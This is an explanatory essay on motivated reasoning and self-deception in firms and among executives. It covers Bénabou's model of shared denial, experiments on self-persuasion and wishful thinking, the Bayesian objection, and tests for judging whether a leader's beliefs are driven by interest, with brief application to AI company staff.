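Here q is the probability of good news, H is the value of effort on the project after good news, and L is its value after bad news, which is negative because carrying on does damage. k is the share of each person's outcome that depends on their colleagues. The right-hand side is the harm that colleagues in denial do to each person, and the left-hand side reflects the temptation to deny bad news that would exist anyway. The condition applies only to people who care moderately about hope. Whatever their colleagues do, people who care very little about hope will face the facts, and people who care a great deal about it will avoid the facts.

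Suppose good news has a probability of 90%, H is 10 and L is −5. The left-hand side is then 0.1 × 15, or 1.5. If a fifth of each employee's outcome depends on colleagues (k = 0.2), the right-hand side is 1, and the condition fails. If the company pays its staff largely in shares, so that k rises to 0.6, the right-hand side becomes 3 and shared denial can take hold. But if bad news were as likely as good, the left-hand side would be 7.5, and no amount of shared ownership would be enough.

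In the model, companies are therefore most prone to denial when their projects usually pay off but occasionally end in disaster. A worse disaster makes mistaken effort more harmful, which can shock a group out of denial, but it can also frighten a realistic group into denial if its members' fates are closely tied.

Companies usually give employees shares so that they will care about the whole firm. Bénabou argues that shares also make bad news about the firm harder to face, while a single employee can do little to change the outcome. He notes that employees of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, had on average 58% of their pension portfolios in its stock. Most never moved the money, though they could have done so at almost any time. Employees of the investment bank Bear Stearns still held 30% of its stock on the last day.

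People who privately expected a collapse would probably have sold, so these losses suggest that many employees sincerely believed in their companies. They don't show that the employees were in denial, because fraud hid much of Enron's trouble, whereas everyone in Bénabou's model sees the bad news.

In a study he cites, Cheng and colleagues (2012) make a more useful comparison. Mid-level managers who worked on mortgage securities were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the housing bubble than real estate lawyers or financial analysts who covered other industries. They were also slower to sell as prices fell. Since they were risking their own money, they probably believed what their industry told its customers. But years of rising prices, rather than wishful thinking, might have persuaded them, and people who were optimistic about housing may have been more likely to take such jobs.

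When Bénabou wrote, he knew of no formal study of motivated thinking in a whole firm, and relied on case studies and official investigations. After the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia, for example, investigators found that NASA's staff had reinterpreted signs of trouble as acceptable. Investigators rarely write reports about organizations that ignored warnings and came to no harm, so we can't use these cases to estimate how often denial leads to disaster.

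Leaders matter more than other people in this model. Employees can lose their jobs if leaders invest too optimistically, but leaders lose little if employees work too hard. Employees therefore have a much stronger reason to adopt a leader's denial than the leader has to adopt theirs. A leader who accepts bad news can make it safer for everyone else to accept it too.

The model also explains why people who want honest criticism may not listen to it. Before bad news arrives, everyone can agree that shared denial would leave them worse off on average, but once the news is bad, they may all prefer not to hear it. Bénabou concludes that organizations should protect dissent in advance, for example by adopting rules for whistleblowers or appointing someone to argue the other side.

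An AI company whose staff own shares fits parts of this description, since its technology is new, its profits could be large, and a serious failure could be very bad. Selling the shares would protect an employee from a fall in their price, but not from an accident that harmed everyone. People outside the company couldn't escape such an accident either, so under the model they have a reason for denial too. Leaders such as Amodei also talk openly about the dangers of AI, which suggests they aren't denying them. If these companies have a shared blind spot, it is more likely to be about whether their own work adds to the danger. Employees who came to doubt that Anthropic reduces the overall risk would have to reconsider their work as well as their savings.

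### Convincing oneself in order to convince others

In 2011, the psychologist William von Hippel and the biologist Robert Trivers argued that people deceive themselves to deceive others better. Someone who believes a false claim has nothing to hide, and so avoids the nervous movements or hesitations that may give away a deliberate liar. The same year, Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber linked reasoning itself to argument. *persuasion and self persuasion* (2020), a short account by researchers who tested the idea, summarizes their view as the claim that the need to argue drives people's beliefs.

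A 1995 experiment by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues bears on both ideas. As Bénabou and Tirole describe it, pairs of participants received the same file about a lawsuit over a traffic accident. One represented the plaintiff and the other the defendant. They bargained over a settlement, and delays cost them money. Each also predicted how the judge had ruled, with a reward for accuracy.

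Participants who knew their side before they read the file made very different predictions from their opponents, and their bargaining often stalled or broke down. The differences were much smaller when participants learned their side only after reading. Both groups had the same information and the same reasons to want a good settlement, so the bias seems to have arisen largely as people read. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) found that learning the role first widened the gap between opponents by about one standard deviation, a large effect. A later replication found an effect about half that size.

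This experiment can't separate persuasion from comfort, because participants had to argue for their side and also stood to gain if it was right. Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, came closer to doing so. They gave 288 people an intelligence test and told half of them that they could earn €15 by convincing others, in short face-to-face interviews, that they had done well. Everyone then privately estimated the chance that they were in the top two of their group of four, with money at stake for an honest answer. Those expecting to persuade someone put it at 62.0% on average, and the rest at 57.8%. The true average was 50%, so both groups were overconfident.

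The difference was only just statistically significant, and was no longer significant when the researchers left out one unusually pessimistic participant. They found a similar difference (60.8% against 54.4%) when they repeated this part with 400 more people. They also looked for evidence of other explanations, including the pleasure of looking forward to success and a wish to feel less guilty about lying, and found none. But their evidence that people were responding to the benefits of persuasion was only suggestive.

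The researchers also tested whether confidence made participants more convincing. Before the interviews, each participant saw a colored ball that hinted at their result but was wrong a quarter of the time, so two people who had done equally well could differ in confidence by luck. For each percentage point of extra confidence, interviewers raised their estimate of the participant's chance of being in the top two by about a third of a point. Some of this increase came from what participants claimed and some from how they came across. But confidence gave no clear advantage with interviewers who had taken a short course on spotting lies, although the researchers had expected it to help more with them.

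Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) found that people who expect to persuade others look for information in a way that brings them more good news. This makes them more confident, which makes them more persuasive. The effect on confidence was small. Schwardmann and colleagues calculated it at about a tenth of a standard deviation.

Debating competitions offer a more natural test, because they randomly assign experienced debaters a side to argue. Schwardmann and colleagues surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments. After learning their topic and side, the debaters had 15 minutes to prepare, and then estimated how likely it was that factual claims helping one side or the other were true. In a debate on free movement in the EU, for example, one claim was that more than 35% of British people in a 2018 survey had seen more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen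 Area, which has no internal border checks. The debaters also estimated how likely their side was to win most of the debates in other rooms, so that the answer wouldn't depend on their own skill.

The two sides held the same factual beliefs at the start of the tournament. After 15 minutes of preparation, they were about 7 percentage points apart on the facts and about 6 points apart on which side would win in other debates. An hour of debate hardly changed these gaps. The factual gap fell to about 5 points and the gap in confidence rose to about 8, even though debaters could now list more arguments for the other side. On two of the researchers' three measures, the gap was larger than the one that debaters' own politics predicted. The third measure, how debaters divided money between charities, showed only weak signs of self-persuasion before the debate.

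At the two online tournaments, the researchers varied the prize for accurate answers between €5 and €50. The larger prize didn't reduce the bias about facts, and any reduction in confidence was too small to distinguish from chance. More experienced and successful debaters were less biased about the facts but just as biased in their confidence.

This seems to happen partly because debaters put more work into arguments for their own side and then fail to allow for this when they judge which side is stronger. People can easily make that mistake without being unusually prone to self-deception. Debaters whose beliefs happened to match their side also scored higher, as one would expect if sincerity helps. Even so, the average effect was only about a fifth as large as in laboratory studies. The researchers suspect that some laboratory experimenters chose topics likely to produce a strong effect,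 and that journals favor striking results.

### What this means for executives

Chief executives spend much of their time persuading people who are looking for signs of doubt. Investors want to know whether the founder expects the company to succeed, and recruits who care about safety want to know whether the company is sincere about its mission. If executives are like the debaters, they probably start to believe their pitch while preparing it.

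Being paid to recommend something can have a similar effect. In an experiment by Chen and Gesche (2017), which Schwardmann and colleagues include in their review, people who earned a commission for recommending an investment became about 17 percentage points more likely to choose it for themselves.

Self-persuasion makes it harder to tell strategic speech from sincere belief. An executive might knowingly overstate the case for a new model to investors in January and believe it by June. The executive's public and private statements in June would then match, so comparing them would not reveal the earlier overstatement. Evidence of what the executive thought before the company needed the argument would be more useful.

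The effect may well be larger in executives than in debaters. Debaters argue a side for about an hour and may have to argue the opposite in the next round, while an executive may defend the same position for years. But executives have some choice about what to argue, and many probably believed it before they took the job. Seven points isn't a large shift, though it would be enough to move someone from thinking a launch is probably unsafe to thinking it is probably safe.

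The lawsuit experiment suggests that people who assess the risks of a new model could guard against bias by writing down their conclusions before they learn what the company plans to do with it. This would be hard to arrange inside an AI company, where everyone can guess that the plan is to release the model. It would be easier with outside reviewers, provided the company didn't choose them for their views.

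### Reasoning with no audience

*Why Motivated Reasoning?*, an online essay, objects that a lot of motivated reasoning happens when nobody else is there to persuade. Its author describes playing the computer game Civilization at 10 pm, knowing it is time for bed, and deciding that this turn isn't a natural stopping point. In other cases there is an audience, but the reasoning makes things worse, as when people insist they did nothing wrong although an apology would obviously be better received.

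The author thinks that motivated reasoning has no purpose and is a side effect of how the human mind developed. On this view, people have an old, short-sighted way of choosing what to do and a newer ability to plan far ahead. The older way leads them to do whatever will keep the pleasure going, which now includes finding excuses that satisfy the part of them that plans, and evolution has not had time to fix this.

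One of the readers who replied suggested that the player is persuading another part of their own mind. That may be true in some sense, but if an audience can be inside someone's head, it's hard to see what would count as reasoning without an audience. Another reader pointed out that gamblers overrate their lottery tickets even though this brings them no immediate reward, unless the belief itself is a reward. Brunnermeier and Parker assume that it is, and their model doesn't need an audience. The idea that false confidence helps people stick to their plans fits the late-night player less well, because this player's excuses help defeat the plan.

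A third reader thought that motivated reasoning needs no special explanation. If the brain works by searching for thoughts that seem good, people will naturally learn to feel better by avoiding thoughts of unpleasant possibilities. They would do this both alone and with others, whether or not it helped them.

Defenders of the persuasion view can also say that self-deception first evolved to help people persuade others and then spread to other uses, a possibility that Bénabou and Tirole mention. This would explain the late-night player, but it's difficult to test. The experiments support the narrower claim that people become more confident when they expect to persuade someone, even in private answers with money at stake. That could be true however self-deception evolved.

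For a company that wants better judgments, it matters more which motive is causing the bias now. If the need to persuade causes most of it, the company could get more accurate estimates from employees who never have to pitch to investors or recruits. But if the main cause is comfort, those employees may be just as biased when they own shares and want to think well of their work.

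## The view that no motive is needed

Some psychologists and political scientists doubt that most of the evidence shows people fooling themselves, whether for comfort or to persuade others. In their view, people judge new evidence by what they already believe, which is often sensible. This looks like wishful thinking because most people already believe what they would like to be true.

### Why wishes and prior beliefs are hard to tell apart

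Few researchers dispute that people rate experts and their findings by whether they agree with them. *Seeing the same evidence differently* (2026), a study of how the public judges scientific expertise, treats this pattern as well established. Researchers disagree about the cause, which is hard to identify because motives and prior beliefs usually predict the same judgments, a problem called observational equivalence. In *Partisan Bias in Political Judgment*, Ditto, Celniker and colleagues (2024) point out that supporters of a political party have both beliefs and loyalties, and that welcome news usually fits both. For example, someone who opposes the death penalty typically both hopes and expects that it doesn't deter crime, so a study finding that it does is both unwelcome and surprising.

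Random assignment doesn't automatically solve this. Researchers can give people studies that differ only in their findings, as in the classic experiments on capital punishment, but changing the finding changes both how welcome and how surprising the study is. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that the field's standard designs often can't support conclusions about cause.

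Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, found the same problem throughout research on opinions about climate change. To demonstrate motivated reasoning, a researcher must show that a person has a directional goal and that it shapes how they handle information. Most studies show only that some people didn't change their minds. In one, a message about the scientific consensus persuaded Democrats and less knowledgeable Republicans, but not knowledgeable Republicans. The knowledgeable Republicans may have been protecting their views, or they may just have trusted climate scientists less.

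Even people who become less supportive of a policy after reading an argument for it may have a good reason. In another study, Republicans read one of eight messages in favor of more government action on climate change. None increased their support, and three reduced it. People who think a speaker is addressing an audience with interests opposite to their own can sensibly do the reverse of what the speaker recommends.

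Druckman and McGrath say that directional reasoning is difficult to identify, not that it is rare. Distinguishing it from distrust of a source matters to anyone who wants to change a leader's mind. A leader who distrusts a source may listen to the same finding from a source they trust, but a leader who dislikes the finding will probably start to doubt the new source too.

### One reader with two standards

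Suppose a reader thinks a claim is 80% likely to be true and doesn't care whether it is. A research group the reader knows nothing about will publish a report on the claim. The reader thinks the report is equally likely to be reliable, with a 90% chance of being right, or worthless, with a 50% chance.

A reliable report will agree with the reader if the claim is true and the report is right, or if the claim is false and the report is wrong. The chance of this is:

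(0.8 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 0.1) = 0.74

A worthless report will agree half the time. So if the report agrees with the reader, the chance that it was reliable rises to:

(0.5 × 0.74) / (0.5 × 0.74 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.60

A reliable report will disagree only 26% of the time. If the report disagrees, the chance that it was reliable falls to:

(0.5 × 0.26) / (0.5 × 0.26 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.34

The group and its method are the same in both cases, but the reader's trust in the report is 60% in one and 34% in the other. The reader has judged the same method by two standards without wanting either result to be true. People do the same when they conclude that a bathroom scale is broken because it shows they lost 30 pounds overnight. Hahn and Harris (2014), in *What Does It Mean to be Biased*, argue generally that a surprising report should lower people's trust in its source as well as their confidence in what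 they believed.

The reader still learns from the report. Their belief in the claim rises from 80% to 90% if the report supports it and falls to 63% if the report opposes it, so the opposing report changes their belief more. If two separate groups publish reports, one on each side, the reader then gives the supporting report a 55% chance of being reliable and the opposing one 26%, but their belief in the claim returns to exactly 80%.

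So people can rate two similar studies very differently without wanting either to be right. But participants in the capital punishment experiment also became more convinced of their views after seeing evidence on both sides. This reader would not, so skeptics need a further explanation. Hahn and Harris describe a simulation by Olsson in which agents follow Bayes' rule, learn from the world and from each other, and adjust their trust in others. Most agents reached the truth, but some came to believe a falsehood and to distrust everyone who disagreed. Groups' beliefs can therefore diverge even if no member wants a particular conclusion to be true.

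There is also a limit to how much a prior belief can excuse. Even a reader who was completely certain of the claim should give the contrary report about a 17% chance of being reliable, because reliable reports are wrong a tenth of the time:

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.17

If someone starts with the same view of the report and then dismisses it as certainly worthless, no prior belief could justify going that far.

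Some researchers reject even the milder discount. Celniker argues in his doctoral thesis, *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases* (2022), that a study's result has no bearing on whether its sample was large enough. Druckman and McGrath, who are skeptics themselves, also say that someone who only wants to be accurate will judge evidence independently of the belief it concerns. Hahn and Harris's argument is strongest when readers can't see how the researchers did the work, because the result is then a clue to mistakes readers can't check for. It is much weaker for what readers can see for themselves, such as sample size.

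### Rating a study before seeing its results

Celniker and Ditto made the most direct attempt to separate wishes from prior beliefs in *Of preferences and priors* (2024). They hid a study's results from some of the people who rated it. They ran four experiments with 4,010 people in total, and Celniker's thesis describes the experiments in detail.

In one of them, 912 people read about a study that compared murder rates in ten pairs of neighboring states, where only one state in each pair had the death penalty. They had already said how strongly they supported capital punishment, a rough measure of what they wanted to be true, and how well they thought it deterred violent crime, a measure of prior belief. Half of them rated the study's methods before learning its result, and the other half rated them after learning that the study had found that the death penalty deters crime.

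Among people who hadn't seen the result, those who doubted that the death penalty deters crime rated the study's methods 5.22 out of 7 on average, and those who believed it rated them 5.19. Among people who knew the result, the doubters' average was 4.11 and the believers' was 5.32. Nearly all of the bias came from doubters rating the study lower.

When Celniker analyzed both measures together, each explained a little of the bias that the other didn't. Support for the death penalty uniquely explained about 1% of the variation in ratings, and prior belief about 2%. The two shared about 12%, so most of the bias could have come from either.

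Even that 1% is uncertain. Each measure was a single question, and people who supported the death penalty usually also thought it was a deterrent (the correlation was 0.76). One question can't measure all of someone's beliefs about deterrence, so the question about support may have measured some of the prior belief that the question about deterrence missed. The same problem could have made prior belief look more important than it was.

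The other experiments don't settle the matter. In an earlier one with the same materials, prior belief seemed to cause the bias. In one about trigger warnings, which alert people to distressing content, only support for the warnings had a clear effect. In the largest experiment, 1,762 people judged a study of whether liberals or conservatives are more biased. Liberals who knew the result was unflattering to their side rated the study 0.81 points lower than similar liberals who didn't know the result. For conservatives, the drop was 0.59 points, and the difference between the two sides could have been due to chance.

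Two other findings from the experiment with 912 people support the skeptics. Celniker asked participants about their emotions just before they rated the study, and these explained at most about 6% of the effect of knowing the result. Emotions should explain more than that if unwelcome results bias people by upsetting them, although people may not notice or report a mild feeling. Participants who rated the study before learning its result moved about 0.7 points on a seven-point scale toward thinking that the death penalty works. Celniker found no significant difference among those who knew the result first, so people can apparently complain about a study's methods and still learn from it.

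More analytical people might be less biased, or they might be better at explaining away results they dislike. Celniker found some signs of the second in this experiment, but not in the larger one. McKenna and Dunning (2024) gave 2,799 people data from studies of gun control. In two of their three studies, participants reached the right conclusion more often when the data suited their politics. But McKenna and Dunning explained this differently from the popular theory that people with more statistical skill use it selectively.

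Researchers can also try to change people's goals instead of measuring their wishes. Druckman and McGrath describe an experiment by Bolsen and colleagues about a 2007 American energy law. Participants supported the law if their own party had endorsed it and opposed it if the other party had. But if the researchers told them beforehand that they would have to justify their position, the endorsements made no difference. The groups presumably had similar prior beliefs, so this is better evidence that goals matter. It isn't conclusive, because people who expect to justify a position may just read more carefully and rely less on a party's endorsement as a shortcut.

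Skeptics have more trouble explaining experiments that randomly assigned people a side in a debate or the role of "farmer" or "baker". Participants' beliefs then moved toward whatever suited their side or role, which shows that wishes can affect beliefs. The skeptics' case is strongest when people's wishes and beliefs already match, as with political partisans and probably most executives.

### Good news and bad news

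If people believe what they want, good news should change their minds more than bad news. Tali Sharot and colleagues tested this in 2011 by asking participants to estimate their chance of misfortunes such as cancer, telling them how common each misfortune was, and asking them to estimate again. Participants changed their estimates more when the average risk was lower than their first estimate than when it was higher.

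Hahn and Harris object that people with no bias can produce the same result. Someone might think that the average person has a 30% chance of getting a disease, but put their own chance at 20% because nobody in their family has had it. They then learn that the average is really 25%. The researchers count this as bad news because 25% is higher than 20%. But the average is lower than the person thought, so their own estimate should fall to about 16%. They have reasoned correctly, but the results make them look like someone who refused to accept bad news.

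The opposite mistake can happen with people who have reason to think their risk is high. But most of the misfortunes in these studies happen to fewer than half of people, so more people have evidence that their risk is low. Simulated agents that followed Bayes' rule exactly still looked optimistic. Sharot and a colleague published a rebuttal to this line of criticism in 2017, and Hutmacher and colleagues consider the dispute unresolved.

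Hahn and Harris also point to a pattern that wishful thinking doesn't explain. People tend to think they are less likely than average to suffer rare misfortunes but more likely than average to suffer common ones, though they would presumably want to avoid both.

A better method is to calculate how much each person should change their mind and compare that with how much they do. Two studies from 2011 did this for people's beliefs about their intelligence, and one also covered attractiveness. Both found that people responded more to good news than to bad, but some later experiments found no such difference.

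Differences between people may be part of the reason. Gonzalez-Fernandez's *Belief Bias Identification* (2024, last revised March 2026) developed a model to separate several biases that earlier methods could confuse. In a laboratory experiment, people differed widely, with some biased toward optimism and others toward pessimism. A group containing both types could look unbiased on average, so an average is weak evidence about any one chief executive.

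People are also slow to change their minds when they have no stake in the answer. In experiments from the 1960s, participants saw colored chips drawn from one of two bags and judged which bag it was. One bag might be 60% red and 40% blue, and the other the reverse. Someone who sees eight red chips and four blue ones, each put back before the next draw, should be about 84% sure that they came from the mostly red bag. Participants were generally less sure than they should have been. A leader who is slow to accept new evidence may therefore just be doing what most people do.

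### Where a wish could enter

Joseph Sommer and his colleagues Musolino and Hemmer have proposed something of a compromise. People can't choose to believe the Earth is flat, for example, but they can choose to look for evidence that it is flat or try to debunk the evidence that it is round (Sommer 2023). On this view, a wish can affect which evidence people look for and how they evaluate it, but the final step, updating the belief itself, may still be rational. *Cognitive Processes and Judgmental Strategies in Belief Updating* (Sommer 2024) describes updating as fast, unconscious and roughly Bayesian, and returns to experiments like those with the colored chips to try to separate it from the earlier steps.

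If Sommer is right, researchers who compare the effects of good and bad news may be looking too late in the process. Someone who hardly reacts to bad news may already have judged the source to be poor, and then updated correctly on the little evidence that remained.

There is reasonable evidence that people choose information they expect to like. Hahn and Harris cite a 2009 meta-analysis of 67 studies in which people were, on average, almost twice as likely to choose agreeable as disagreeable information, although some studies found the opposite. Hutmacher and colleagues report that even clinical psychologists do this when making diagnoses. The evidence about memory is weaker. An earlier meta-analysis found little or no average tendency to remember agreeable information better, and Hahn and Harris note that 40% of the studies pointed the other way. This may be because people who want to argue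 against something need to remember it.

The philosophical paper *Belief* disputes the view that updating is free of motives. It argues that people update many beliefs quite well but sometimes resist changing those central to how they see themselves, even when the evidence is good. But it is hard to distinguish someone who accepts the evidence and refuses to update from someone who has just found a reason to doubt it.

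In *Study examines what drives belief* (2023), a Rutgers University article, Sommer warns that people will probably disbelieve accurate evidence and try to discredit it. But he thinks his account at least lets others argue with them about evidence instead of "mysterious irrational reasons for belief".

### Prior beliefs that began as wishes

The skeptics explain people's reactions by their prior beliefs, but an earlier wish may have helped to form those beliefs.

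Suppose someone is undecided about a claim but would like it to be true. There are ten reports on it, five on each side, and each is as likely to be reliable as the one in the earlier example. They read all five reports that support the claim but only two that oppose it. If they make no allowance for the three they skipped, they become 93% confident in the claim.

Suppose that from then on they reason perfectly and no longer care about the answer. When an eleventh report contradicts the claim, they give it a 24% chance of being reliable, whereas someone still undecided would give it 50%. A researcher who met them at this point would find no sign that they had wanted a particular answer, and would be right about how they reason now but miss how they came to believe the claim.

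Hutmacher and colleagues discuss a similar argument. It can be rational to judge new evidence by old evidence, but only if people gathered the old evidence rationally, and people actively choose which sources to trust. They raise the same difficulty about Celniker and Ditto's experiments. Measuring someone's wishes and beliefs separately doesn't show whether one caused the other.

A belief can also cause a wish. An engineer who concludes from good tests that a new bridge design is safe will probably start to hope that the city builds it. After a few years, the engineer has both a strong belief and a strong wish, and the belief came first. Critics who say that a leader's prior beliefs came from earlier wishes therefore need evidence of what the leader wanted and believed when those beliefs formed. Without that requirement, they could dismiss any belief that someone now has a motive to hold.

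### Five tests for an outsider

Outsiders can't run experiments like these on a chief executive, but they can look for cases where the executive's wishes and prior beliefs would have led to different actions.

The most useful test is whether the leader's belief changed when their interests changed but the evidence didn't. A clear shift is good evidence of either wishful thinking or strategic speech. It is hard to know that the evidence stayed the same, though, because someone who joins an AI company may receive shares and see its confidential test results in the same week. A belief that didn't change shows less, because selection could explain it.

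Outsiders can also check whether the leader said in advance what would decide the question. People who already prefer one answer can adjust their criteria to fit it. Celniker gives the example of employers who decide that experience matters more than education, or the reverse, depending on which their favorite candidate has. Some scientific journals avoid this problem by agreeing to publish a study because its methods are strong, whatever it finds. An AI company can do something similar by publishing a capability threshold, a level of model ability that triggers stricter safeguards.

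If a leader sets a criterion in advance and follows it to an unwelcome result, the result can't have influenced the choice of criterion. But the leader may have chosen one that was almost certain to produce the result they wanted, so it matters whether anyone at the time thought it could produce a different one. Dropping a criterion doesn't prove motivated reasoning either, since experience may show that the criterion measured the wrong thing. This explanation is more believable if the leader pointed out the problem before the criterion became inconvenient.

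A third test is whether the leader holds contrary evidence to the same standard as welcome evidence. Even the reader with no wish trusted one report more than the other, so a moderate difference in trust shows very little. A difference is more informative when it concerns a feature that anyone can see. For example, a prior belief doesn't justify dismissing an unwelcome report because it relies on only 50 interviews while citing a welcome report that also relies on 50. Outsiders can also compare the leader's stated confidence with how harshly they treat contrary reports. Someone who says they are 80% sure has little reason to treat every contrary report as worthless. But a double standard is evidence of bias, not necessarily of a wish, because people may also look harder for flaws in findings that merely surprise them.

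Comparing what leaders say in public with what they say and do in private mainly tests whether they are sincere. Druckman and McGrath warn that survey respondents sometimes give answers they don't believe, for example to show party loyalty, and executives have stronger reasons to do this. If a leader calls a risk negligible in public but pays for expensive protection against it, they probably don't believe what they said. If their words and conduct match, they are probably sincere, though their belief could still come from wishful thinking. Conduct is usually better evidence than private messages, since executives know that a court or a journalist may read what they write.

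The last test is whether the leader has accepted conclusions against their interests on other questions. Someone who canceled a profitable product because of a worrying test has shown that they can follow unwelcome evidence, provided that canceling it really hurt them and wasn't also good publicity. But this may reveal little about their other beliefs. Hutmacher and colleagues cite recent studies that found no stable traits that made some people more prone to motivated reasoning, although research on open-minded thinking has had mixed results. A founder might admit that a product failed and still be unable to consider that the company shouldn't exist. Accepting an unwelcome conclusion is therefore much better evidence when it concerns the same question as the convenient belief.

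## How far evidence limits what people can talk themselves into

On Kunda's account, people reach the conclusions they want only when they can justify them, so they are less restrained when more conclusions can be justified. The limit seems fairly tight for self-image, since extraverts who had learned to value introversion still described themselves as more outgoing than introverts did. But people know a lot about themselves, while an executive forecasting sales of a product that doesn't exist yet has much less evidence to work with.

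### Forecasts that are just high enough

In *Instrumental Bias in Motivated Reasoning*, Boiney, Kennedy and Nye (1997) studied this limit in business judgments, including forecasts and decisions about new products. Participants with a reason to want a particular conclusion biased their numerical estimates about as much as that conclusion required, but stayed within what seemed reasonable. They were at least as confident in their estimates as participants who had no such reason.

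Suppose an executive wants to launch a product. Similar products have won between 8% and 14% of the market, so any forecast in that range is defensible, and someone with no stake in the launch would forecast 10%. If the company requires a forecast of at least 9%, the executive can give that same 10%. If it requires 12%, the executive's forecast rises to 12%. If it requires 18%, no defensible forecast is high enough to justify the launch.

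This executive's forecast depends on the hurdle, even though the hurdle doesn't affect how many people will buy the product. An executive who was simply an optimist would give the same forecast whatever the hurdle was. The bias changes the decision only when the hurdle is between 10% and 14%, because the product would pass a lower hurdle without the bias and fail a higher one even with it.

The executive can get from 10% to 12% without making any single claim that looks wrong. Suppose the forecast assumes that 50% of customers will hear of the product, 40% of those will try it, and 50% of those will keep buying it:

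0.50 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.10

If the executive raises each assumption by 6% of its value, to 53%, 42.4% and 53%, the forecast becomes about 12%. Few colleagues would argue about the difference between 50% and 53%. With ten assumptions instead of three, the same small increases would take the forecast from 10% to almost 18%:

0.10 × 1.06¹⁰ ≈ 0.18

A complicated forecast can leave much more room for motivated reasoning than any one of its parts. The range of 8% to 14% limits the executive only if someone compares the final figure with the results of similar products.

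This also affects what a board can learn from a forecast. A forecast of 12% is fairly informative if the hurdle was 9%, because the executive had no need to go that high. If the hurdle was 12%, the board learns little more than that 12% was defensible. A single forecast that exactly meets its hurdle proves nothing, but a company whose forecasts nearly all land just above their hurdles probably has a problem.

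Boiney and colleagues found that motivated participants even said they would be confident using their estimates outside the setting that created the motive. In the example, the executive might reuse the 12% forecast when deciding how large a factory to build. Someone who had knowingly exaggerated to get the launch approved would have good reason to return to 10% for the factory, since an oversized one would waste money. Willingness to reuse the figure therefore suggests sincerity but doesn't prove it, because people who have deliberately skewed an estimate are unlikely to tell a researcher that they doubt it.

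### Where the slack comes from

Evidence limits people less when the standard is vague. In 1989 David Dunning, Judith Meyerowitz and Amy Holzberg found that people rate themselves more favorably on traits that can mean many things, such as sophistication, than on traits with a narrow meaning, such as punctuality. People can define sophistication by whatever they do well. Asking participants to list their criteria before they rated themselves made no difference, but they rated themselves lower when they had to use a list that someone else had written. If the same is true in business, asking executives to state their criteria won't help much unless somebody else has a say in them.

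Uncertainty about the facts can have the same effect even when everyone agrees on the standard. In 1995 the psychologist Christopher Hsee used the term "elastic justification" for cases where people let a tempting but irrelevant consideration influence a decision because the relevant one is uncertain. For example, suppose a company requires a manager to open an office in the cheaper of two cities, and the manager would like to live by the sea. If the inland office would cost exactly $5 million and the seaside office $5.4 million, the manager has to choose the inland one. But if estimates for the seaside office range from $4.8 million to $6 million, the manager can settle on $4.9 million and choose the coast. The manager has still followed the company's rule, and would probably deny that wanting to live by the sea affected the decision.

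Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, tested the effect of ambiguity directly. In their first experiment, 60 people saw a striped pattern for about a seventh of a second and had to say whether it tilted left or right. One of the two tilts carried a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock a few seconds later. Participants' answers had no effect on whether the shock came, so they did best by reporting accurately what they saw. The researchers kept switching which tilt was dangerous, so a habit of seeing one tilt more often can't explain the results.

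Participants identified 72.3% of the safe patterns correctly but only 68.6% of the threatening ones. When the tilt was easy or moderately easy to see, the gap was about 2.5 percentage points, which could have been due to chance. It rose to about 8 points for the hardest patterns. Three further experiments replaced the shock with a loss of money, and in each the gap was again larger when the pattern was harder to read. Across all four experiments, which included 1,114 people, accuracy averaged 78.1% for safe patterns and 69.8% for threatening ones.

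People seem to engage in wishful thinking more to avoid a fear than to enjoy a hope. In a fifth experiment, Engelmann and colleagues gave 600 people equivalent payoffs, described to half of them as losses and to the other half as gains. The loss group showed wishful thinking of about 14 points, while the gain group was slightly pessimistic. This may explain why experiments that offer people gains have had mixed results. In Guy Mayraz's experiment, for example, "farmers" and "bakers" tended to forecast prices that suited their roles. Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez found the opposite tendency when they repeated the experiment in 2022, so it is now much weaker evidence that a financial interest alone can bias a forecast.

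The form of a question can also leave more room for bias. In *People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments*, Park, Windschitl and colleagues showed 269 students about six minutes of a close college basketball game. A coin toss had assigned each student a team, and students would get a candy bar if their team won. The researchers stopped the video with ten seconds left, when the red team led by one point and the white team had the ball. Of the students asked which team would win, 75.4% named their own, compared with 48.9% of those asked which team was more likely to win.

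The two questions are logically almost the same, and each allowed only two answers. Most of the difference came from students assigned to the white team, which looked slightly less likely to win. Among them, about 74% of those asked for a prediction said white would win, but only 31% of those asked about likelihood thought white had the better chance. In another study, people saw a request for a prediction as more like asking for a hunch, and a request for a likelihood as more like asking for an assessment, though this difference was modest.

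Experts do something similar. Park and colleagues cite research on oil exploration in which many industry experts predicted that a well would succeed even though they had put its chance of success below 30%. A board that asks whether a project will succeed may therefore get a more hopeful answer than one that asks for a percentage. But percentages don't remove the bias entirely. When participants in the electric shock experiment stated how confident they were, with a financial incentive to answer honestly, they were about as biased as when they just named the tilt.

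### When contrary evidence builds up

Redlawsk, Civettini and Emmerson (2010), in *The Affective Tipping Point*, measured how much bad news it takes to put people off a politician they like. They ran a mock presidential primary and analyzed the results of 189 people from eastern Iowa. Participants had 25 minutes to read about four fictional candidates from their own party, and chose what to read from headlines that didn't reveal whether the news was good or bad. After about seven minutes they rated the candidates. From then on, a computer could alter any item about a participant's favorite so that the candidate took a position the participant opposed. The chance of this happening to each item was 0%, 10%, 20%, 40% or 80%, depending on the participant's group.

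The researchers fitted a curve to the results and estimated that support for the favorite rose until about 13% of the information was unwelcome, then began to fall. Support didn't drop below the level for a candidate with no unwelcome positions until about 28% of the information was unwelcome. Participants who saw the most unwelcome information had less than a 20% chance of voting for their original favorite.

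The fall is better established than the rise. The three groups that saw the least bad news didn't differ significantly from one another, so a little bad news may have had no effect. Other results, however, suggest that participants were defending their favorite candidate. They spent about 10% longer reading unwelcome items than welcome ones, and those who saw a small amount of bad news later remembered the most good things about the candidate.

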